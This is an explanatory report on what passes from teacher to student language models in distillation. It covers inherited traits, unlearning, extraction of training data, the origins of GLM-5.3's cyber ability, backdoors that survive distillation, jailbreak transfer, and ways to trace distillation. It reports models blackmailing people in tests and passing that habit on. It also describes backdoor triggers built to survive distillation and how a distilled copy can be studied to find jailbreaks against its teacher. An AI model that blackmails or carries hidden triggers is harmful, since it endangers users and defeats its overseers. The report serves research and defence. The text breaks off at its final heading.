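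The filter may even have helped pass the habit to the student. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the mix of tasks left after filtering could itself carry information about the teacher. Dang and colleagues couldn't establish whether it did.

### Teachers that nobody altered

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) used released models as teachers without modifying them. Each teacher answered about 20,000 general prompts, and student models from other developers were trained on the answers. The results depended heavily on the trait and the student.

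Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to become despondent when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A Qwen3.5 base model trained on Gemma's answers showed more negative emotion than one trained on Llama's, though much less than Gemma itself. This happened even though a filter had removed every answer with any sign of such emotion. A stricter filter that discarded twice as many answers lowered the student's average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

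Gemma 4 31B almost always resorts to blackmail in a test where it finds evidence of an affair. Training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Gemma's answers raised its blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%, but a Qwen3.5 base model trained on them almost never blackmailed anyone. Removing the 4% of prompts that involved roleplay made no difference to Nemotron's blackmail rate. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with those of a Qwen chat model cut the rate to 8.7%.

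The third trait Conmy studied was the denial of facts that embarrass the Chinese government. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of such facts on a set of test questions. The filter found and removed only 4 answers out of 20,000 that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. Still, a small Llama base model denied about 1% of the facts before training on Qwen's answers and 35% afterwards. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered the rate to about 5%.

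This is hard to reconcile with the results for R1's students, which censored less than 1% of prompts on similar subjects. But the two studies measured different things: R1's censorship consisted of stock answers and refusals, while Conmy counted false denials. The training data also differed, and early follow-up work suggests that general political content in Conmy's prompts may explain the difference. If so, the student learned from related material that the filter wasn't designed to catch.

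The training method may exaggerate several of these results. Tang and Yen, Dang and colleagues, and Conmy all fine-tuned their students with LoRA add-ons. In experiments with prose answers, Feng and colleagues found that LoRA passed on a teacher's preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes all of a student's parameters might see less transfer from the same data.

### Students of Claude and GPT

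The closest evidence on a commercial teacher concerns working habits. SWE-agent-LM-32B is a coding model made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving software problems. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) reduced the work of ten coding agents to sequences of actions such as searching, editing and testing, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each agent took each action. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

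The divergence between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student, a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on Claude's records, was 0.25. Different generations of the same model family averaged about 0.52, and one model running in two different software frameworks scored 0.53. Teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, which was to create a file and immediately run a test. The comparison covers only one teacher-student pair and doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B before this training. Claude's records also showed the habits openly, so the student could learn them by imitation. The result therefore doesn't show whether a student would pick up values that never appear in its training text.

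Comparing a distilled model with ordinary models isn't enough to show that it inherited values from its teacher. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Without the teacher's rate, we can't tell whether the extra stereotyping was inherited or was a side effect of the training. Even if a commercial model made the same choices as Claude, the cause might not be distillation. Its developer might have wanted the same behaviour, or its pre-training data might have included Claude's answers from the web.

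A better test would be to train two copies of one base model on answers to the same questions from two commercial models whose values differ measurably. Both copies would then go through the developer's usual reinforcement learning and safety training before being compared. A small version needn't cost much. Conmy spent about $3 on Gemma's answers and $30 on training the student, not counting filtering. Answers from Claude or GPT would cost more.

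## Can a student learn what the teacher was meant to withhold?

Providers deliberately withhold some capabilities and training data from their customers. A model may be able to explain how to attack a computer network but refuse to do so, and the data that made it good at mathematics is usually a trade secret. How much of this a student can learn depends on what the teacher's outputs reveal. A capability that doesn't show in those outputs does not seem to transfer, at least when the student starts from scratch. Other knowledge passes indirectly. Researchers have found that training on a safeguarded model's permitted answers can raise a student's ability in restricted areas. A teacher that has memorised its private training data may also repeat some of it.

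### Suppressed capabilities

Developers can try to remove a capability from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. The usual methods change what the model writes but leave much of the capability in its parameters, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student inherits the capability that remains.

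They trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then made it unlearn Korean. In a second experiment, they taught a model with 300 million parameters arithmetic, then made it unlearn multiplication and division. One of their three unlearning methods trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens whenever the unwanted material comes up. In the arithmetic model, this cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from about 87% to 80%.

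The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same design with random starting parameters. The student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, and its training material included Korean. But after each Korean token, its target was the teacher's nearly even spread and not the token that actually came next. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the teacher gives each a probability of 1/V, the loss at that position is

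$$\sum_v \frac{1}{V} \log \frac{1/V}{p_S(v \mid c_n)}$$

This is lowest when the student also gives every token a probability of 1/V. The formula gives the correct next token the same weight as every other token, so the student isn't trained to favor it.

To measure how much unwanted knowledge each model still had, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on the unwanted material for 500 steps and tracked how quickly it improved. They repeated this at ten learning rates and reported results for the one that worked best for the attacker. The suppressed teachers recovered quickly. Their students took much longer, and some relearned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted material. The weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher on which unlearning had gone badly. That teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it was supposed to lose.

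Imitating a teacher that lacks a capability can hide that capability in a student that already has it, but doesn't remove it. In another experiment, two students learned to match a teacher that had never seen Korean. One started from random parameters and the other from the model that knew both languages. Both ended up matching the teacher's outputs almost exactly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the first learned it about as slowly as the teacher would have, while the second recovered it quickly. The researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic.

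Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger α made relearning harder but required more distillation to restore the wanted skills. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

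The results were less impressive on a more realistic task. The researchers took Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and tried to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge that helps people make weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Damage and repair made relearning slower in every configuration. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original training. They expect a developer with more compute to do better, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

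### Memorised training data

A company's training examples may be worth more to a rival than any single answer from its model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such examples from models whose training data is public, so they could check the results. They use "alignment data" to mean any dataset chosen to shape a model's behaviour or improve a particular skill, such as mathematics.

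The researchers gave OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue. Developers usually introduce these markers in post-training, so the model tends to produce text that resembles its post-training data, often a question followed by an answer. They collected a million samples and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples used to fine-tune the model.

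Counting exact or nearly exact copies would have missed most of the matches. One sample reproduced a maths problem's numbers, correct answer and explanation but changed some of the wrong options. A character-by-character comparison gave it a similarity of 0.70, well below the 0.9 often used as the threshold for memorisation. Barbero and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It gave the same pair a score of 0.986. They estimate that character matching undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold. Some examples were much easier to recover than others, especially those that resembled material from earlier stages of training.

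They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering by Google's Gemini 2.5. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of the same base model fine-tuned on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
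| Following instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |

A model trained with reinforcement learning also leaked its training data, which is more surprising because this method rewards a model's answers and doesn't explicitly train it to write the questions. The model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reproduced some of its training problems word for word. Training had raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. A Qwen model trained on 57,000 extracted problems did about as well on four maths benchmarks as one trained on the original 57,000.

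Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation can amount to training indirectly on the teacher's dataset. The word-for-word copies are good evidence that some examples leak. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because a trained model's questions and answers would teach a student much of the model's skill even if none of them came from its training data. Training another student only on the samples that had no close match in that data would have helped separate the two effects.

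It is also unclear how far the result applies to closed models. The method requires control of the chat markers, which closed providers insert themselves, though Barbero and colleagues think a user might be able to imitate them. An ordinary distiller also writes the questions and receives only the answers, so is less likely to get back whole training examples. If extraction did work on a closed model, it would give the distiller the prompts that Nathan Lambert considers the hardest part of catching up.

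### When a hidden capability stays behind

The student failed to learn Korean because the teacher's outputs contained almost no useful information about it and the student had no Korean of its own. The memorised maths problems reached the student because the teacher wrote them out. A company that distils a rival's model will often be in neither situation.

The student usually starts from a base model that was already trained on much of the public internet. If that base model has the withheld capability, suppressing it in the teacher achieves little, as with the student that could already use Korean. The capability may not appear until the student is fine-tuned, but the fine-tuning examples that bring it out needn't come from the teacher.

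The teacher may also still have a capability that it refuses to use. As Lee and colleagues point out, training a model to refuse leaves the capability intact. The capability can then influence answers the model is allowed to give, and a jailbreak can expose it directly.

A shared base model gives a skill another way to pass from teacher to student, as when the Qwen student got better at counting letters from a copy's ordinary answers. Nobody had suppressed the skill in that teacher, so the experiment doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' results. But it does mean leaving a skill out of the training examples isn't enough to keep a closely related student from learning it.

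Korean and English are also unusually easy to separate. A model can lose nearly all its Korean and still write good English, but finding a security flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing an ordinary bug. A teacher that is useful for programming will probably reveal some of what an attacker needs, and a student may work out more of it through practice.

### What GLM-5.3's cyber ability shows about its teachers

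This makes it hard to infer a model's teachers from what it can do. One example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced in August 2026. It is discussed in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the committee's Republican chairman released in November with his counterpart on the House Homeland Security Committee. One of the report's main findings is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In the foreword, the chairmen write that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. They also cite an American developer's assessment that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

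*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be Anthropic's own assessment, reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building exploits without human help. Anthropic sells competing models, but the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. It completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

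The chairmen go further and write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. The evidence for this is mixed. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, but CAISI (2026) judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on one exploit benchmark and completed 130 tasks on another, compared with 78.0% and 247 tasks for Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

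Even if GLM-5.3 had equalled Mythos Preview on every test, this would say little about how it got there. Let E be the finding that the two models are equally capable, T the hypothesis that GLM-5.3's ability came mainly from American models' outputs, and N the hypothesis that it came mainly from Z.ai's own training. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

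Equal ability supports T only if it is more likely under T than under N. Suppose the two explanations start out equally probable, and equal ability has a 60% chance under T and a 50% chance under N. Observing equal ability would then raise the probability of T from 50% to only about 55%.

GLM-5.3 may well have learned its hacking skills through reinforcement learning rather than from a teacher. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check whether an exploit works. eWeek reports that Z.ai credits the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. That doesn't rule out a teacher, since another model may have helped make the environments, and GLM-5.2 may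 already have learned from American models.

However, Mythos Preview is an unlikely teacher. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so Z.ai would have needed a leak or a compromised account to collect many of the model's outputs. Other American models were much easier to reach, but Anthropic says Mythos Preview was the first model with this ability. If Z.ai learned from those other models, GLM-5.3's resemblance to Mythos Preview would still have to come partly from somewhere else.

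The White House has described distilled models differently from the House report. Its April 2026 memo said that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as an example. If he is right, a model's scores don't show whether it was distilled. Records of what Z.ai asked American models, or unusual mistakes that GLM-5.3 shares with only one of them, would be much better evidence of distillation.

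## Do backdoors and other vulnerabilities carry over?

A teacher may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, or weaknesses that its developer never noticed. Most known backdoors disappear in distillation because the student never sees the trigger, but researchers have built some that survive. Unplanned weaknesses are harder to trace between models. The best evidence that they carry over is that jailbreaks found on a student work more often on the teacher after the student has trained on the teacher's harmless answers.

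### Why most backdoors disappear

Suppose a share f of the training prompts contains the trigger. The student's average loss is then

$$L = (1-f)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + f\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

If f is zero, the second term vanishes, and training doesn't directly teach the student how to respond to the trigger. Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, and that rarity also keeps the triggers out of the distillation data.

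*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six known backdoors that made a Llama 2 model fulfil harmful requests. With the trigger present, the teachers fulfilled between 10% and 93% of such requests. The researchers trained students to match the teachers' token probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. No student fulfilled more than 5.7% of the triggered requests, and the trigger never raised a student's rate by more than three percentage points.

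### Backdoors that survive

Those six attackers hadn't planned for distillation, so De Muri and colleagues next tested backdoors designed to survive it. The teacher's answers to ordinary prompts still looked normal, but its probabilities carried traces of the backdoor, and the student learned from those probabilities. One backdoor made the model fulfil harmful requests and another made it answer in French.

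The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Llama student did each of these things. The triggers were designed for the general instructions.

| Behaviour and training prompts | Clean teacher's student, no trigger (%) | Backdoored teacher's student, no trigger (%) | Backdoored teacher's student, trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, general instructions | 10.0 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| Harmful answers, user conversations | 9.0 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
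| Harmful answers, code | 9.0 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Harmful answers, maths | 20.0 | 15.8 | 24.0 |
| French, general instructions | 0.0 | 1.9 | 62.8 |
| French, user conversations | 0.0 | 3.5 | 13.4 |
| French, code | 0.0 | 1.9 | 50.2 |
| French, maths | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.6 |

The French backdoor clearly passed to the student, but the results for harmful answers are more mixed. After training on conversations or code, the student fulfilled no more harmful requests with the trigger than a clean teacher's student did without it. Triggers designed for a wider range of data worked better. With one of them, the student trained on conversations fulfilled 59.9% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 6.4% when it was absent.

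De Muri and colleagues also distilled a Llama 2 teacher into a model from another developer, Mistral. The student answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. It fulfilled harmful requests 20.7% of the time with the trigger and 21.1% without it. The researchers count both results as transfer, but the trigger made no difference to how often the student fulfilled harmful requests, because the student had become less safe in general.

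### Text carries less than probabilities

These students all learned from the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders mostly can't get from the leading closed models. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, triggered refusals carried over much less through text. With a trigger of the kind De Muri and colleagues designed, a Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered requests when trained on the teacher's probabilities, but only 1.5% when trained on its text, the same as before training.

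Other knowledge did pass through text in the same experiments. When a teacher had trained on questions from a school science benchmark, its answers to unrelated questions raised a small Qwen student's score on that benchmark from 50.0% to 57.3%. With a clean teacher's answers, the student scored 49.2%. A skill probably passes more easily than a backdoor because it slightly changes many answers, while a backdoor changes almost none until the trigger appears. The researchers ran most of these settings only once.

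Text can carry a backdoor if teacher and student share a base model and the dataset is very large. In *Beyond Owls*, a Qwen teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a female name. Its students trained only on lists of numbers. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. A student trained on the numbers without the probabilities needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

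Unlike a backdoor, a planted bias shows in the teacher's ordinary answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), such a bias passed to the students, which gave biased answers more often than the teacher did.

A company that trains a student on a closed model's text is therefore unlikely to pick up a rare backdoor by accident. The risk is greater for a developer who downloads an open-weight teacher from an unreliable source and trains a student on the teacher's output probabilities.

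### Does the student keep the exact trigger?

A student that misbehaves when the trigger appears may have learned the teacher's rule, but it might instead react to any odd string, or have learned the backdoor from contaminated prompts rather than from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Inherited or Learned?* using three teacher–student pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and the students 0.5 or 1 billion.

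The trigger was a meaningless two-letter string that made the teacher refuse an ordinary request. It appeared in 150 of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation, either at a random place or at the end. The researchers also tested every model with six other two-letter strings. If A is the refusal rate with the trigger and Cⱼ the rate with the j-th other string, the model's selectivity is

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

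A model that refuses only after the exact trigger scores 1, while one that refuses after any odd string scores 0. The table shows the refusal rates in percent.

| Pair and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 |
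| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 |

Students often learned a different rule from their teacher's. When the trigger appeared at random places, every student was less selective than its teacher. The Qwen student was less selective because it had hardly learned the backdoor, and the Gemma student because it had extended the backdoor to more strings. When the trigger came at the end, the Llama student was much more precise than its teacher, which refused after most unusual endings.

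Much of this effect came from the contaminated prompts. Sumit and colleagues trained further students without a teacher, on human-written answers plus the same 150 triggered prompts with the refusal attached. With the trigger at the end, selectivity reached 0.89 for the Llama student, compared with 0.91 after distillation, and 0.77 for the Gemma student, compared with 0.81. Because the backdoor formed without a teacher, checking the teacher for backdoors would not have protected either student.

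Only the Qwen student needed its teacher to learn the backdoor. It refused about 10% of requests ending in the trigger when trained without a teacher, 62% when trained on the teacher's text, and 95% when also trained on the teacher's probabilities. This is consistent with the weak transfer through text in "Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation", because here the text included the teacher's refusals. But the student without a teacher was trained on those refusals too, so the gain from 10% to 62% must come from the teacher's 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a related model's answers are easier to learn than human ones, which leaves a small student more capacity for the few contaminated examples.

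A test of a distilled model can largely miss a backdoor if it places the trigger somewhere other than where the teacher learned it. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request also refused in 44% to 89% of cases when it appeared in the middle. Their students refused in only 10% to 14% of cases with the trigger in the middle, but in at least 85% with it at the end. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with several trigger positions and with harmless strings for comparison. They also recommend training a student without the teacher to see what the data contributes.

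When none of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was practically zero in every pair. Sixty contaminated prompts out of 3,000 weren't enough to produce it in the Qwen student, but 150 were. Adding clean data to a contaminated set isn't a reliable remedy. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that contaminated examples with little or no effect on their own could teach a trigger-dependent trait once clean examples were added. In Tang and Yen's experiments, another teacher's answers did dilute an inherited disposition, but that disposition didn't depend on a trigger.

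### Weaknesses nobody planted

Students can also copy their teacher's ordinary mistakes. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 small models on images, sounds and text, and compared distilled students with models trained without the teacher. Where distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, the student's agreement with the teacher rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right.

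This shows that errors pass to students, but the difference may partly be a ceiling effect. Suppose an independently trained model already agrees with 95% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Distillation can then raise agreement by at most 5 points on the right answers and 60 points on the wrong ones.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied weaknesses to jailbreaks. They tested 20 open-weight models on 10,329 prompts from an existing benchmark. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each one, the 100 others that a model represented most similarly inside its network. If G₁ and G₂ are the resulting sets of neighbouring prompts for two models, their similarity is

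$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

For example, two models that share 44 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt score 44/156, or about 0.28, and two that share 59 score 0.42. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, but no highly similar pair shared only a few.

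Angell and colleagues then used distillation to make models more similar. In three pairs of models from different developers, they trained the student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Similarity rose most between a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the distilled student transferred better to the teacher than those that were strong against the student before distillation. This held for both the benchmark's prompts and jailbreaks tailored to the student.

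Their explanation is that a jailbreak exploits how a model represents a prompt internally, so it also works on models that represent the prompt similarly. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Similarity and jailbreak transfer both rose, but the increases didn't closely match, and distillation also changes other things, such as the student's style. A good comparison would be a student trained on a third model's harmless answers. If jailbreaks found on that student also began to work better on the original teacher, learning from that particular teacher couldn't be the whole reason.

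Other experiments suggest that a common origin matters less than expected. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested 150 small models prompt by prompt. On average, their weaknesses correlated with those of a released model at 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. The models in one group of twelve had nearly the same average vulnerability (0.46 to 0.51), but different prompts broke different models.

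### Two directions of risk

People who use a student may be exposed to flaws that its developer never introduced and doesn't know about. If the teacher's provider later fixes such a flaw, existing students still have it. The evidence for this risk is good for some planted backdoors and for ordinary mistakes, but weaker for jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues write that their students inherited the teachers' vulnerabilities, but their distillation experiments tested jailbreaks from the student on the teacher, not the reverse.

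Angell and colleagues did measure a risk to the teacher's provider. Anyone who has a student's parameters can study it outside the provider's monitoring and may learn something about the teacher. This doesn't require the teacher's answers to dangerous questions, so training the teacher to refuse more firmly doesn't remove the risk. The researchers recommend safeguards outside the model, such as programs that screen prompts and answers. A student doesn't copy these, so studying it would be less useful for getting past them.

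Similarity between models can help defenders too. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared the behaviour of 82 models from 24 providers. They identified susceptible models with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation needs. Borrowing a defence from a model that behaved similarly also worked somewhat better than borrowing one from another model by the same provider. A provider might therefore use what it learns about a distilled copy to protect the original.

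### Tests on current models

The experiments on jailbreak transfer used teachers with at most 27 billion parameters, and the students in Sumit and colleagues' main comparisons had at most 1 billion. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers planted the backdoors themselves. No published study appears to have distilled a current frontier model and tested for shared jailbreaks or inherited backdoors.

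*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest result for a commercial student. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acquired a trigger-dependent preference from a deliberately poisoned dataset written by Google's Gemma 3.

*JailBound* (2026) tested jailbreak transfer to newer models without distillation, by taking prompts that worked on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trying them on many others. They succeeded 61% of the time on a newer Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the most resistant, with Google's Gemini models in between. Belonging to the same family didn't reliably predict shared weaknesses. The prompts worked about equally well on a smaller Qwen2.5 model (41.9%) and on a Llama model of similar size (41.2%).

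## Can providers trace or prevent distillation?

Providers can look for evidence of distillation in a finished student model or in the records of the accounts that collected the teacher's answers. Tests on a student can suggest which model taught it but seldom prove it. Account records are better evidence, though only the provider can inspect them. Prevention improved quickly in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that extracting their models' hidden reasoning had become much harder. Their defences do less to protect the answers, which customers need to read and a student can still learn from.

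### Traces of the teacher's style

A student model might pick up its teacher's favourite words. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested whether those words can identify the teacher. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on summaries, explained answers and replies to instructions from five open-weight teachers in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's writing.

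Shared words were almost useless for identifying a student's teacher. A classifier that used only the similarity between the student's text and a teacher's scored about 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Picking the teacher that gave the student's text the highest probability didn't work reliably either. Gemma, for example, gave low probabilities to summaries written by its own student.

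Sentence structure was more informative. The researchers replaced each word with its part of speech, so "a quiet but moving" became determiner, adjective, conjunction, adjective. They took the 50 most common four-word patterns in the teachers' writing, trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart by them, and ran it on the students' texts. It named the right teacher for 51% to 71% of texts, depending on the task, where guessing would give 20%. Exact word sequences did slightly better on replies to instructions and worse elsewhere. (The paper's text and table disagree by up to eight points, but all the figures are well above chance.)

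Pooling thousands of a product's answers would help an investigator if the classifier's errors were independent. They may not be, since a student whose style happens to resemble another teacher's could be misidentified repeatedly. The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list, so it will pick one of the five teachers even if the real teacher is missing from the list or there was no teacher. These students were tested immediately after distillation, but Wadhwa and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning or a mixture of teachers could blur the signal, and commercial models usually involve both.

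### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also plant a trace deliberately. In one common kind of text watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens select a share γ of the vocabulary at each position, known as the green tokens, and the provider's software makes these slightly more probable. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If G of a text's N tokens are green, the count lies

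$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

standard deviations above what chance would give.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues found that a student trained on watermarked text inherits a weak preference for the same green tokens. They could detect it with a false-alarm probability below one in 100,000 even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark. A weak preference is enough because the investigator can generate as much text from the student as they like. If half the vocabulary is green and the student picks green tokens 51% of the time, z is an unremarkable 0.6 over 1,000 tokens but rises to 6.3 over 100,000, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries. The investigator has to leave repeated phrases out of the count, because the same context always selects the same green tokens, so repeats add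 no new evidence.

In later work, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues found that a developer who expects a watermark can remove the inherited trace while keeping the skill. Watermarks are therefore more likely to catch careless distillers than determined ones, and they can't help trace distillation from text that a provider sold before it began watermarking.

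Watermarking a model's answers can have little effect on honest users. When Google DeepMind compared ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini answers in 2024, some with its SynthID-Text watermark and some without, it found no loss of quality. The bigger problem is that outsiders need the watermark's key to check an accusation of distillation, and publishing the key makes the watermark much easier to remove.

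### Models that give another model's name

Chatbots sometimes identify themselves as a rival's model. This is weak evidence of distillation, though people often take it as proof. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT, so a model trained on web text may give the most common answer when a user asks what it is. Public fine-tuning datasets can also contain such statements, so a developer can train on them without ever prompting the rival's model.

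A model that gives its own name proves even less, since developers routinely train models to do this. A fairer test would compare the model with others trained on web text from the same period. If the others mostly call themselves ChatGPT and this one calls itself Claude, its training probably included text written by Claude. But the developer could have got that text second-hand.

### Finding traits nobody thought to test for

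Developers that distil their own models, or someone else's with permission, know which model was the teacher, but they may still worry that the student has inherited something unwanted. They can test for a trait they suspect, but subliminal learning could pass on one that nobody has thought of.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for such traits in the students' parameters. One teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records the change in its parameters, written Δⱼ for the j-th copy. The tasks require different skills, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in much the same way.

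Averaging the changes isn't enough, because skills that many of the tasks share can be much larger than the trait. The method therefore also measures how much the changes vary between the m datasets:

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top$$

Here Δ̄ is the average change and û is the estimated direction of the trait. Suppose four copies move by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a skill. The average change is 1 along the trait and 5 along the skill, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait.

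Egan and colleagues tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which they instructed to prefer a particular animal. The model wrote training data for ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the students trained on the other nine tasks and subtracted it from the student trained on that one. This removed the preference without harming performance on the task. When they pushed a student far along the direction to learn what it meant, the student began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A reader could therefore recognise the trait without having guessed it in advance, although pushing the student further produced nonsense.

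The method always returns some direction, even when there is no harmful trait. In ordinary distillation, the most consistent change might be only the teacher's writing style, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested one model and only animal preferences, and they leave traits that need a trigger, such as backdoors, to future work. The method also helps little in tracing a rival's student, because the investigator would need several students trained separately on the same teacher's data.

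### What account records can show

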